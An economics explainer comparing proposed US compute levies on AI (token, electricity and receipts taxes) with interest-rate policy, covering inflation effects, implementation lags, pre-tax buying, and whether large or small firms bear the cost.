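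The central bank's first difficulty is inflation. Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages (wages adjusted for inflation). Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. Later, weak spending by workers might call for an interest rate below zero, which a central bank can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf don't consider a slump inevitable, or even the most likely result.

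They recommend cutting taxes on labor or subsidizing employment. Either policy makes workers cheaper relative to machines, as a compute levy would, but it does so by lowering firms' costs, which helps contain inflation. They also assume in their model that machines are cheaper than people at every task machines can do, so a levy too small to close that gap would raise firms' costs without saving any tasks from automation.

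A government could use the revenue from a levy to cut labor taxes, but the current proposals would fund only a very small cut. Salinas's tax would raise enough to lower the combined payroll tax rate of 15.3 percent by about 0.015 percentage points, or $9 a year for someone earning $60,000.

### If the central bank offsets the levy

The Fed would probably ignore the price effect of any levy now before Congress. If AI makes up 1 percent of business costs, a 10 percent token tax that firms pass on in full would raise prices once, by 0.1 percent. An electricity tax that adds 0.2 percent to the price of AI would raise prices by 0.002 percent. Even the token tax would affect measured inflation less than a planned change in statistical method, which, according to the September minutes, would lower the Fed staff's August 2026 inflation estimate from 3.8 percent to 3.6 percent.

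A much larger levy could present the Fed with the same problem as a big increase in tariffs, which also raise firms' costs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Fed Governor Barr (2025) warned that tariffs could raise inflation and unemployment at the same time. Raising interest rates would then reduce inflation but eliminate more jobs, while cutting them would support employment but add to inflation. If the levy was meant to protect jobs, a rate rise in response could easily eliminate more of them than the levy saved.

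A rate rise might not work well against inflation in that situation. *The scars of supply shocks* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2023) models disruptions such as a jump in energy prices, in an economy where firms invest to become more productive and invest less when demand is weak. Employ America, a think tank, concludes from the paper that raising rates during such a disruption may be counterproductive, because lower investment reduces what the economy can produce. A compute levy would be a much smaller shock than an energy crisis, but this risk would be greater if AI became a major source of productivity growth.

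The Fed could instead cut rates if the levy reduced spending too much. A cut of 0.44 points in the required return would cancel the effect of a 1-cent tax on a new B200. But a cut that large would also make ordinary buildings about 4 percent cheaper to own and add far more spending than the tax had removed. The Fed would need only a tiny cut to restore total spending, so data centers would still face most of the tax, while home builders and other borrowers would gain slightly.

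The Fed normally changes rates in steps of a quarter point, and a levy's effect on the economy might be too small to justify one. The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would reduce long-run output by less than 0.05 percent, which is almost certainly too small. The government could also restore some of the lost demand by spending the revenue from a levy, which would give the Fed even less reason to act.

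A levy is most useful as a complement to monetary policy when AI itself is causing inflation. In October 2026, many Fed officials observed that the AI buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of technology goods, Lichtenberg reports. The buildout is straining the labor supply too. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, told reporters that employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, couldn't hire heating and cooling technicians because data centers were taking them all, according to Axios.

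Raising interest rates would free up those technicians indirectly. Donovan argues that the Fed could offset AI demand only by creating "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that respond to its decisions. A levy that slowed data-center construction would directly reduce demand for technicians, chips and electricity, and might allow the Fed to keep mortgage rates lower.

The proposed levies are probably too small to do this. Salinas's tax would add about 1 percent to what a new chip has to earn, and Warner's bill about 3 percent. Wyden's plan would add about 6 percent if it combined a 3 percent receipts tax with the loss of the write-off. A levy would also do little while chips are scarce worldwide. And if the government spent the revenue building roads or housing, it could compete for the same construction workers.

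## How long does each instrument take to work?

A central bank can raise interest rates in a day, but the largest effect on output comes a year and a half to two years later. A federal compute levy would start more slowly, because passing the law and collecting the first payment could easily take more than a year. Some AI prices could then change within weeks, while construction and hiring would take years to adjust. AI changes so quickly that by the time a levy had its full effect, the technology could be very different from the one legislators had in mind.

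### The stages of delay

The inside lag is the time between a problem arising and a policy decision, including the time it takes to recognize the problem and agree on what to do. The outside lag is the time between the decision and its effect, including the time it takes to put the policy into force and for people to respond.

| Stage | Policy rate | Compute levy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Weeks to months | Months to years, if the problem is jobs lost to AI |
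| Decision | Up to about seven weeks between scheduled meetings | Months to years |
| Implementation | One day | Weeks to two years or more |
| Response of prices the policy affects directly | Often begins before the decision | Days for token prices, up to several years under fixed-price contracts |
| Response of investment | Largest after about a year and a half | Weeks for chip orders, one to several years for new data centers |
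| Response of jobs | Largest after about two years | Probably one to three years |

It takes longer to recognize the need for a levy meant to protect jobs from AI. The US government publishes employment figures about a week after each month ends, soon enough for the Fed to notice that unemployment is rising. But the figures don't show whether AI caused the rise. Some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and others leave jobs unfilled without saying why. Convincing evidence might come only from research published a year or more later.

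A short inside lag is less useful if the outside lag is long. Cagan and Schwartz point out that a central bank can lose the advantage of acting quickly if its policy works slowly, because forecasters can't reliably predict what the economy will need by the time the policy takes effect.

### What researchers have found about interest rates

The economist Milton Friedman told Congress in 1959 that monetary policy works "with a long lag and with a lag that varies widely", according to the radio program Marketplace (2023). His evidence came from 18 business cycles he had studied with Anna Schwartz. Growth in the money supply peaked about 16 months before the economy did, on average, and the gap ranged from 6 to 29 months in individual cycles, as quoted in *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015).

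Those dates can't establish that money growth caused the turns in the economy. The same problem arises with interest rates, since the Fed often cuts them because it expects a recession. If the recession comes anyway, output falls after the cut, which then looks useless or even harmful.

Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, tried to solve this problem. They read the Fed's minutes, transcripts and internal memos to work out what rate it intended at each meeting from 1969 to 1996. They subtracted the part of each change that the Fed's own forecasts could explain, leaving the part made for other reasons.

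After a one-point rise of this kind, industrial production begins to fall in five months and reaches its lowest point after about two years, 4.3 percent below where it would have been. Prices barely move for 22 months, but after four years they are 6 percent lower. When Romer and Romer used ordinary changes in the policy rate instead, prices appeared to rise for the whole four years. The choice of which rate changes to count can therefore change the direction of the result as well as its timing.

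Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005), in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy*, found a slightly quicker response with a different method. They estimated how nine economic measures moved together from 1965 to 1995, assuming that output and prices can't react to a rate change in the same quarter. After an unexpected cut, output, consumption and investment peak in about a year and a half and return to normal after about three years. Inflation peaks after about two years. The interest rate stays lower for only about a year, so these peaks come after the cut has worn off.

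Employment tends to change slightly later than output, because employers usually cut overtime and leave vacancies open before they lay people off. In later work covering 1946 to 2016, Romer and Romer found large effects on unemployment as well as on output and inflation. They judged that the Fed had probably caused another shock in 2022 and expected it to reduce output substantially in 2023 and 2024. Inflation fell, but the US economy grew by close to 3 percent in both years. Other forces, such as government spending and recovering supply chains, may have hidden the effect of higher rates, and the economy may also now respond differently.

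Markets react to announcements, which is one reason to expect a faster response. The Fed gives more guidance about its plans than it used to, and lenders set long-term rates according to what they expect. The average rate on a 30-year US mortgage rose from 3.1 percent at the end of 2021 to about 3.9 percent in early March 2022, just before the Fed began raising rates.

Estimates for the years since 2009 suggest that inflation now responds most after about one year, down from more than three years previously. The margin of error is wide, and the estimates give no clear sign that unemployment responds any sooner.

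Dilts Stedman, Lusompa and An (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Monetary Policy*, conclude that the Fed's newer tools have lengthened the period over which news about policy spreads and people make sense of it. Borrowing costs may therefore start to rise before a decision and keep adjusting long after it. The full effect doesn't necessarily come earlier, and about two years is still a sensible assumption for jobs.

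### From a bill to the first payment

Any compute-levy bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Fed, by contrast, has eight scheduled meetings a year and can call emergency ones, as it did twice in March 2020.

Legislatures can move faster when the government has a firm majority. Britain announced a windfall tax on oil and gas producers on May 26, 2022, applied it from that day and passed the law seven weeks later. But oil and gas companies already filed special returns, which gave the government an existing set of taxpayers that a token tax would lack.

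Writing the rules can take longer than passing the law. Congress approved a 1 percent tax on share buybacks in August 2022, and the tax applied from January 2023. The Treasury did not finish the rules for reporting and payment until mid-2024, and most companies had to make their first payment that October, 26 months after the law passed. But companies knew the rate all along, so the tax could influence their decisions before they paid anything.

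An electricity tax should need the least preparation because utilities already meter the power. Virginia asked for its first payment in September 2026, two months after the tax began, although much of the money seems to have arrived late. A token tax would first need rules on cached tokens, hidden reasoning tokens and foreign sellers. Senator Wyden's receipts tax would need a formula for companies that use their own data centers, and a way to audit it.

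Removing a bad tax can be slow too. In a 1961 article quoted by the research institute AIER, Friedman argued that inertia and politics make mistaken discretionary policies harder to reverse. For example, the US Congress passed a tax on medical devices in 2010 that took effect in 2013, then suspended it from 2016 and repealed it in December 2019. Virginia has reduced this risk by making its tax expire after two years. Even so, the Fed could reverse a mistaken rate rise sooner, at its next meeting.

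### From the first payment to prices

A model company can change its published token prices overnight, and customers without a contract pay the new price on their next request. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it raise fees with 30 days' notice. Such price increases take days or weeks, if competition allows them at all.

Contracts can make the delay much longer, especially for an electricity tax. Cloud contracts usually quote prices before sales taxes, so if the law applies a token tax to the customer's bill, the provider can add it to the next invoice even when the underlying price is fixed. An electricity tax is a cost to the provider, so a customer who has reserved chips for three years at a fixed price pays nothing extra until the contract ends, unless its terms let the provider pass on new costs.

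Suppose a provider's three-year contracts expire evenly over time. A third of the customers on these contracts would face the new price within a year of the tax, and the average wait would be 18 months. Companies that rent space for their own servers would be affected sooner, because their leases commonly charge them for power and any tax on it.

A data center operator with a long-term contract to buy electricity at a fixed price still owes the tax on top of that price, because the tax applies when the data center uses the power. The operator bears the tax immediately, even if its customers are protected from it for years.

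### Chips, buildings and jobs

Individual chips last for years, but most of the computing power in use is new because sales are growing so fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continues, the share of all computing power sold within the last t years is

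share = 1 − 2.5^(−t)

One year after a purchase tax began, chips sold since then would provide about 60 percent of computing power. After two years, they would provide 84 percent. These figures don't account for chips being retired. Since retired chips are mostly old, the true shares would be somewhat higher. The figures also assume that computing power grows as fast in the United States as in the world as a whole.

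By the same formula, if a tax reduces chip purchases by 3 percent from the first day, total computing power is 1.8 percent lower after one year than it would have been without the tax, and 2.5 percent lower after two. The effect is this fast because the industry is growing, so new chips soon make up most of its computing power. It would take much longer if it depended on old chips wearing out.

Data center construction responds more slowly to a tax, because once a developer has paid for the land, the foundations and the grid connection, a small levy rarely makes it worthwhile to abandon the project. xAI opened its first large data center, in Memphis, after about four months of work in 2024, but it used an existing factory. The first part of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 15 months after construction began in June 2024.

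Developers may wait much longer for electricity. In Virginia, Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. Many of the data centers due to open in 2027 are therefore already under construction, and a levy passed at the end of 2026 would mainly affect openings from 2028 onward. Land purchases and permit applications could fall within months, so they would be a better early sign of the levy's effect than the amount of computing power in operation.

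A small rise in AI prices is unlikely to make a company freeze hiring or recruit, even though a freeze can take only a week. Many companies set staffing budgets once a year, so if a token tax begins just after the budget is approved, managers may not reconsider the balance between AI and employees until the following year. They then need time to recruit people and reorganize the work.

Japan's tax credit for equipment took one to three years to raise employment at the firms that adopted robots. A levy changes prices much less, so its effect on jobs could take just as long and still be too small to detect.

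### Buying before the tax begins

A levy can change what companies do before it takes effect. Suppose Congress announces that a 6 percent tax on AI chips will begin next January. A company that buys a $40,000 B200 in December saves $2,400. If it doesn't need the chip yet, though, buying early ties up money while the chip loses value. Early purchase is worthwhile only if

years bought early < tax rate ÷ (required return + depreciation)

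With the 8 percent return and 25 percent depreciation used earlier, the limit is 0.06 ÷ 0.33 = 0.18 years, or about nine weeks. A backup generator that loses only 5 percent of its value a year would be worth buying up to five and a half months early. Losing the immediate write-off is equivalent to a 3.3 percent purchase tax, so it would justify buying an idle chip only about five weeks early. Companies that could use the equipment immediately would buy it even earlier.

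In July 2025, a new US law set September 30 as the last day of the $7,500 tax credit for new electric cars, and many buyers bought early to get it. Electric car sales reached a record in the third quarter and then fell by almost half in the fourth. Comparing only those two quarters would greatly overstate the lasting effect of losing the credit.

If factories were already producing all the AI chips they could, a rush to buy before the deadline would raise prices but hardly change the total number sold by then. The companies most worried about the tax would outbid others for the chips.

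Under Senator Warner's bill, a company would keep the write-off only for chips it had installed and started using before the bill became law, so ordering early would not be enough. Nobody would know the exact deadline in advance, which makes rushing to install chips riskier. Legislators can prevent most of the rush by applying a tax from the day they announce it, as Britain did with its windfall tax, but companies then have no time to prepare.

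An announced electricity tax gives companies no similar reason to buy early, since a data center can't store years of electricity. At first, the tax would mainly make developers reconsider future projects. Token customers might buy prepaid credit before a token tax began, but the law could prevent this by taxing tokens when customers use them.

An expected interest-rate rise causes less of a rush to borrow, because lenders raise long-term rates as soon as they see it coming. Chip sellers have no similar reason to raise prices before a tax begins, unless a shortage or a wave of early orders lets them.

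### What two years means at the pace of AI

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimate that the length of task these models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR tests models mainly on software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and the length a model can complete is the one at which it succeeds half the time.

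The table extends that trend and Epoch AI's nine-month doubling in chip sales. The last column assumes that token prices halve every year.

| Delay | Length of task models can complete | Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times as long | 1.6 times as much | 71% of today's |
| 1 year | 10 times as long | 2.5 times as much | 50% |
| 18 months | 32 times as long | 4 times as much | 35% |
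| 2 years | 100 times as long | 6.3 times as much | 25% |

If a model can do one hour of a programmer's work when legislators draft a bill, the trend implies that its successors could do 100 hours of work two years later. The levy might then apply to jobs that nobody expected AI to threaten when the bill was written.

Small errors in the doubling time compound over two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the task lengths themselves were less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10 percent, the increase over two years could be anywhere from about 67 to 170 times.

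AI may also improve more slowly at ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI reports and 41 times those Google reports. The task length OpenAI reports also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. This is a good reason to doubt that businesses will hand over 100 times as much work to AI in two years, but even if task length doubled only once a year, AI could do tasks four times as long by then.

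The chip trend is less dramatic and may not last either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that growth slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Growth in computing power also understates growth in the work that chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the tax per unit of computing power stayed fixed, the tax on each agent task would fall by more than two fifths in a year, and by about two thirds in two years at the same pace.

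A fixed tax per token that starts at 10 percent of the price would instead reach 40 percent within two years if prices fell by three-quarters in that time. Prices could easily fall faster. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

A late levy is also weaker because companies have already paid to automate. In the earlier example, the retailer would return complaint emails to its staff if token prices rose elevenfold. If it had already spent the full $2 per email on set-up and upkeep and couldn't recover it, token prices would have to rise 21-fold.

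If token prices halve every year, a levy that raises them by 10 percent delays automation by only about 50 days. Introducing the levy can take much longer than that. If it took two years to pass and implement, most of the tasks it was meant to protect would already have become cheap enough to automate.

A two-year lag does less harm in monetary policy because total spending usually changes by only a few percent a year. If inflation is too high today, it may still be too high when an interest-rate rise takes full effect, although reacting late can still make booms and slumps worse. Legislators have less time to correct a misjudgment about AI. They could shorten the wait by passing a small levy before they need a large one, so that definitions, meters and tax returns are already in place. They would still have to decide to raise the rate, but companies could start paying the new rate within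 weeks.

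## Who bears the cost, large firms or small ones?

Large companies would bear most of a compute levy in dollars because they own the data centers and have the biggest AI bills. They could pass most of it on if suppliers could easily add computing power, but not during a shortage. Small businesses can't do much about a price rise, but most spend so little on AI that a rise in interest rates would usually cost them more.

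### Scarce and ample compute

Suppose a government taxes chip rentals at 3 percent and the rent rises by p percent. Customers then rent d × p percent fewer hours, where d is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Owners keep about (3 − p) percent less from each hour, so they offer s × (3 − p) percent fewer hours, where s is the elasticity of supply. The market balances when the two reductions are equal. Solving for p and dividing by the tax rate gives the earlier pass-through formula for a competitive market:

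pass-through = s ÷ (s + d)

On an H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour, the 3 percent tax is just under 9 cents. The elasticities in this table are invented.

| | Scarce compute | Ample compute |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of supply | 0.1 | 10 |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass-through | 17% | 95% |
| Customer pays, per hour | 1.5 cents | 8.4 cents |
| Owner pays, per hour | 7.4 cents | 0.4 cents |

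When chip factories or power connections are at their limit, compute is scarce and owners already charge as much as customers will pay for the available chips. Adding the whole tax to the rent would therefore leave some chips idle. If suppliers can instead add chips at a steady cost, investors buy fewer chips until rents rise enough to cover the tax.

Chip owners may bear a tax at first and their customers later. The shift could take only a year or two, because if sales keep growing at their recent pace, chips sold in the past year will provide about 60 percent of all computing power.

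Unlike ample supply in this sense, a glut of existing chips would make it hard for owners with unsold servers to add a tax to the price until the glut clears.

Market power can raise or lower the share of a tax that sellers pass on to customers. In a simple model with n identical sellers, constant unit costs and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, sellers pass on n ÷ (n + 1) of a tax on each unit. One seller passes on half, and four pass on 80 percent. But if a single seller's customers always buy 3 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, the seller's most profitable price is one and a half times its unit cost, so a $1 tax raises the price by $1.50.

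Fixed-price contracts can delay all of this, because the seller may have to bear the tax until they expire.

### From hyperscalers to small subscribers

A hyperscaler that uses its own data centers often has no direct customer for the computing. When Google runs a model to answer a search, the person searching pays nothing, and advertisers bid according to what a click is worth to them. Google's shareholders would probably bear most of the tax on that computing, at least at first.

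The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff expect Senator Wyden's receipts tax to fall mainly on the companies that are causing the boom and can best afford to pay. Those companies would send the government most of the money, and while chips are scarce they would also bear most of the cost. Once chips are plentiful, the customers who rent them from these companies would bear more of it.

Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, often called neoclouds, are in a weaker position. They compete with hyperscalers on price, and many have sold most of their capacity to a few large customers under long contracts. Under the committee staff's plan, the company that operates a data center and can sell its services generally owes the tax. A neocloud could therefore owe tax on a data center that a hyperscaler has leased in full. If the contract fixed the price before the tax began, the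 neocloud would have to pay the tax out of its margin.

AI start-ups that rent chips at current prices would notice the tax soonest. A start-up that spends $5 million a year on chips would pay about $140,000 more, roughly an engineer's salary, if its suppliers passed on 95 percent of a 3 percent tax. A profitable competitor with the same bill could deduct the extra cost and save about $30,000 in corporate tax at once. A start-up that is losing money would have to wait until it makes a profit to benefit from the deduction.

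A tax charged at several stages would also favor large companies that handle every stage themselves. Suppose a cloud company rents out computing for $50, a model company uses it to make tokens that sell for $100, and a software company uses the tokens in a service that sells for $200. If each paid a 3 percent receipts tax and passed it on in full, the final price would be $210.68. A company that did all three jobs and paid tax only on the final sale would charge $206. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) warns that a compute tax would compound in this way, as tariffs on car parts can. Compounding is a good reason not to tax every sale, but a tax charged only once becomes a smaller percentage of the price at each later stage. Salinas's bill taxes electricity once, and the committee staff would generally tax one operator per data center.

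Large business users can bargain with their suppliers. A bank that spends $10 million a year on tokens might save $500,000 by threatening to move to a competitor unless its supplier absorbs half of a 10 percent tax. The bank would still pay far more in dollars than a small firm.

A small business usually pays the advertised price. If ten employees each have a $20 monthly subscription, the firm spends $2,400 a year, and a 10 percent tax passed on in full would add $240. The seller might instead keep the price at $20 and allow less use each month, which would also pass on the tax, though the customer might not notice.

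ITIF argues that higher costs would discourage AI use, especially at smaller firms, because they have fewer resources. It gives no figures, and a subscription that costs $2 more a month seems unlikely to stop many firms from using AI. The argument is stronger for small companies that build AI products, since computing can be one of their largest costs.

Workers could bear part of the tax too. Economic Forces argues that when investors can easily take their money elsewhere, a tax on capital lowers wages instead of profits. If investors can earn 8 percent abroad, for example, they buy fewer American chips until those chips earn 8 percent after tax. Workers then have less computing power to work with, so they produce less and earn less.

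This is a standard result for capital that moves freely, but it doesn't describe a shortage well, because during a shortage owners earn more than the minimum they would accept. It also concerns average pay, so a call-center employee whose job a model could do might gain from more expensive AI even if other workers lost. Even if workers bore all of the $1.76 billion a year that Salinas expects to raise, it would cost each of about 160 million employed Americans only $11 a year.

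### How many small firms use AI?

Large firms are about twice as likely as small ones to use AI. Willison (2026) charted the Census Bureau's survey results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The figures are averages of six surveys, the latest covering the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Share of businesses that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
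| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Firms with fewer than five employees use AI slightly more than those with five to 19. Many of the smallest firms may be consultants, designers or other professionals whose work suits AI. They also seem to have begun catching up recently, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use didn't change significantly at firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. AI use was then below 20 percent at firms with four or fewer employees.

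AI use across all American businesses rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the latest survey, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Comparisons with later surveys may be less reliable because on October 19 the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, to comply with an executive order. Willison wonders whether the new wording will change the answers.

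Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of employees who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms had 32 percent of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

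A firm's industry may predict how much it would pay better than its size does. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that small businesses also lag behind in Ramp's data, but that industry matters much more. Software and publishing companies are among the most likely to pay for AI, and hotels and restaurants are among the least likely. A levy could therefore cost a 20-person software company more than a restaurant chain with 500 employees. New firms are also more exposed than old ones. According to JPMorganChase, 10 percent of small businesses that started in 2025 were paying for AI within six months.

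The Census survey counts a firm that uses one free chatbot the same as a firm that runs hundreds of agents, but a levy would cost the second firm far more.

So far, AI's effect on staff numbers doesn't seem to depend on firm size. In the bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that answers were similar at large and small firms.

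### Warren's tax and the trouble with thresholds

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax on data centers' energy that rises with their size. "The bigger the data center, the more they pay," she writes in *Warren for TIME* (2026), an op-ed published by her office that gives no rates or thresholds. A data center that uses more electricity already pays more tax under a flat rate per kilowatt-hour, so Warren's proposal would differ from Salinas's only if the rate itself rose with the data center's size.

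Suppose the rate is 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on the first 100 megawatts and 1.5 cents on anything above that. At full use, a 300-megawatt data center would owe about $31 million a year, while three separate 100-megawatt data centers would owe $13 million in total. A company could save almost $18 million a year by splitting a planned 300-megawatt site into three, if the law treated each as a separate data center.

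A tax whose rate rises with the power used at each site could favor large companies over small ones. A hyperscaler with 30 sites of 100 megawatts each would pay the lower rate on everything, while a neocloud with a single 300-megawatt site would pay the higher rate on most of its power. To tax large companies more, the law would have to add up the power of all the data centers each company controls.

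The government would also need to know how much electricity each data center uses. In March 2026, Warren and Senator Josh Hawley asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency that collects energy statistics, to require yearly reports. *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Warren's office, says the data would help hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. The reports would also make a tax based on size easier to administer.

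A tax that starts at a certain size can also discourage growth. Suppose a 3 percent tax applies to all of an operator's receipts once they pass $100 million. An operator with receipts of $100 million owes nothing, but with one more dollar it owes $3 million. If its profit margin before the tax is 15 percent and smaller competitors keep it from raising prices, its receipts would have to reach $125 million for it to earn as much profit as it did at $100 million.

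| Profit margin before the tax | Receipts needed to match the profit at $100 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $143 million |
| 15% | $125 million |
| 40% | $108 million |

Taxing only the receipts above $100 million would remove the jump. An operator with $125 million in receipts would then owe $750,000 instead of $3.75 million. It could still avoid the entire tax by splitting into two companies with $62.5 million each, unless the law counted their receipts together.

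Other measures of size also have problems. A megawatt threshold, as in Virginia and in Salinas's bill, gives operators a reason to split a site into smaller ones. An asset threshold gives companies a reason to lease data centers instead of owning them. The committee staff would therefore extend their rules for the largest operators to data centers that those companies finance or guarantee.

The staff would exempt small local operators from Wyden's tax, provided they don't sell to a hyperscaler. That condition prevents hyperscalers from using small operators to avoid the tax, but it creates another jump in the tax bill. Suppose an operator has $20 million of local sales and a hyperscaler offers it a $2 million contract. If that contract ended the exemption, a 3 percent tax on all $22 million would be $660,000, a third of the contract's value. The operator would probably refuse the contract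 or charge much more for it.

Firms respond to tax thresholds, at least when doing so is easy. Section 179 lets American firms write off equipment immediately up to a yearly limit. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, found that many firms invested within a few hundred dollars of the limit. When Congress raised the limit, firms clustered near the new one. Some firms may have changed only the date of a purchase or how they reported it. Splitting a data center to stay under a threshold takes much more work, but it can save millions.

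Exempting small data centers wouldn't necessarily help small businesses. The committee staff would exempt a company's own small data center if it serves only the company's workforce and the company sells no AI or cloud services. A law firm with 300 employees and its own servers might therefore pay no tax, while a two-person firm that rents from Amazon could pay the tax indirectly through Amazon's higher prices.

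Renting from an exempt operator might not help the two-person firm either. If hyperscalers supply most of the market and the tax raises their prices, an exempt operator can raise its prices too and keep the difference. A token tax could protect small users more directly by exempting, say, the first $1,000 of each customer's monthly bill. A business with 80 employees and Ramp's median spending would have a bill of about $910 a month and owe no tax. Large customers would have a reason to open many small accounts, so the government would have to check who owned them.

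### Tax breaks, interest rates and firm size

An interest-rate rise usually costs a small firm more than a compute levy would. Suppose a firm has ten employees, spends $200 a year on AI for each of them, and has a $200,000 floating-rate loan. A one-point rise in the loan's rate would cost it $2,000 a year. A 10 percent token tax would cost it $200, and an electricity tax that raised AI prices by 0.2 percent would cost it $4. A hyperscaler that pays cash for its data centers would owe the electricity tax but has no loan payments that would rise.

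Small firms also tend to react more strongly when a tax change affects their cash. Zwick and Mahon studied more than 120,000 American firms during two periods of bonus depreciation, 2001–2004 and 2008–2010. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gained most from writing it off quickly, with industries that buy short-lived equipment, which gained little.

When the present value of a firm's deductions rose by 1 cent per dollar of investment, the smallest 30 percent of firms in the sample, measured by sales, invested about 6.3 percent more, and the largest 30 percent invested 3.2 percent more. Firms with little cash invested 7.2 percent more, compared with 2.8 percent more at firms with plenty.

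If these estimates applied to AI, Senator Warner's bill could reduce construction by much more than the roughly 3 percent estimated earlier. For a chip, losing the immediate write-off lowers the present value of the deductions by 12 cents per dollar. Even with the estimates halved to allow for today's lower corporate tax rate, investment would fall by roughly 18 percent at big firms and 31 percent at small ones. But Zwick and Mahon compared firms that gained more from the tax break with firms that gained less. When a whole industry loses the same break, firms can raise prices to make up for part of the loss.

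Firms with no taxable profit did not respond to the write-off, even though they could save the deductions for later years. Warner's bill would therefore cost a neocloud that is losing money little and a profitable hyperscaler more. Electricity and receipts taxes apply whether or not a company makes a profit, so they would be harder on the neocloud.

The classic evidence that tight money hurts small firms most comes from American manufacturing between 1960 and 1991. In *Monetary Policy, Business Cycles, and the Behavior of Small Manufacturing Firms*, Gertler and Gilchrist (1994) studied six periods when the Fed tightened policy or credit became scarce. They estimated that after two years, sales were about 12 percent lower at small firms and 2.4 percent lower at large ones. Small firms made 30 percent of sales but accounted for more than half of the total drop.

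Large firms borrowed to get through the fall in sales and let unsold goods build up, while small firms cut both their short-term debt and their inventories. Gertler and Gilchrist took this as evidence that small firms had trouble borrowing. Their "small" group, though, included companies with at least $100 million in assets in 1986.

Later research with better data found a much smaller gap. *Small and Large Firms Over the Business Cycle* (Crouzet and Mehrotra, 2020) used the confidential records behind the same government survey, covering about 90,000 manufacturing firms from 1977 to 2014. When the economy shrank by 1 percent, sales fell by 2.5 percent at the largest 1 percent of firms and 3.1 percent at the rest. After unexpected interest rate rises, small firms again seemed to fare worse, but most differences were not statistically significant.

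The gap in sales disappeared when Crouzet and Mehrotra accounted for how many industries each firm operated in. Accounting for debt, cash and dependence on banks barely changed it, so trouble with borrowing didn't explain the gap. The largest firms may hold up better because they are more diversified. If so, a hyperscaler that also sells advertising and office software could cope with a compute levy more easily than a neocloud that only rents out chips, even if both could borrow on the same terms.

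Financially strong firms can respond more to interest rates than weak ones. In *Financial Heterogeneity and the Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* (2018, revised 2020), Ottonello and Winberry measured surprises in Fed decisions from 1990 to 2007 by how much interest-rate futures moved in the hour around each announcement, then tracked investment at publicly listed companies. A company's investment responded about a quarter more when its debt was one standard deviation lower relative to its assets, and about half more when it was one standard deviation further from default.

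Their explanation is that a safe company can borrow more without its borrowing costs rising much, so it invests more freely when rates fall. Lenders charge a risky company more for each additional dollar, which limits its response. The study leaves out private companies, including most small businesses, so it doesn't directly contradict Gertler and Gilchrist. But it suggests that a hyperscaler with strong finances could change its investment more than a heavily indebted neocloud after a rate change, even though higher loan payments may hurt the neocloud more.

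Small firms may also face limits on how much they can borrow, whatever the interest rate. *Collateral Heterogeneity and Monetary Policy Transmission* finds that small and heavily indebted American firms mostly borrow against inventory and unpaid customer bills. Both lose value when business is bad, so a rate rise that reduces sales can also reduce how much a firm can borrow, just when it needs more credit.

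## Could the rate move with unemployment, as interest rates move with the economy?

Congress could write a formula into law that raises the tax rate when unemployment rises, and a House bill from August 2026 would do this. The main benefit is that the rate could change quickly, without another vote. But the tax would also go up in recessions that AI did not cause. And because hiring adjusts slowly, a formula strong enough to protect many jobs could raise the rate too far.

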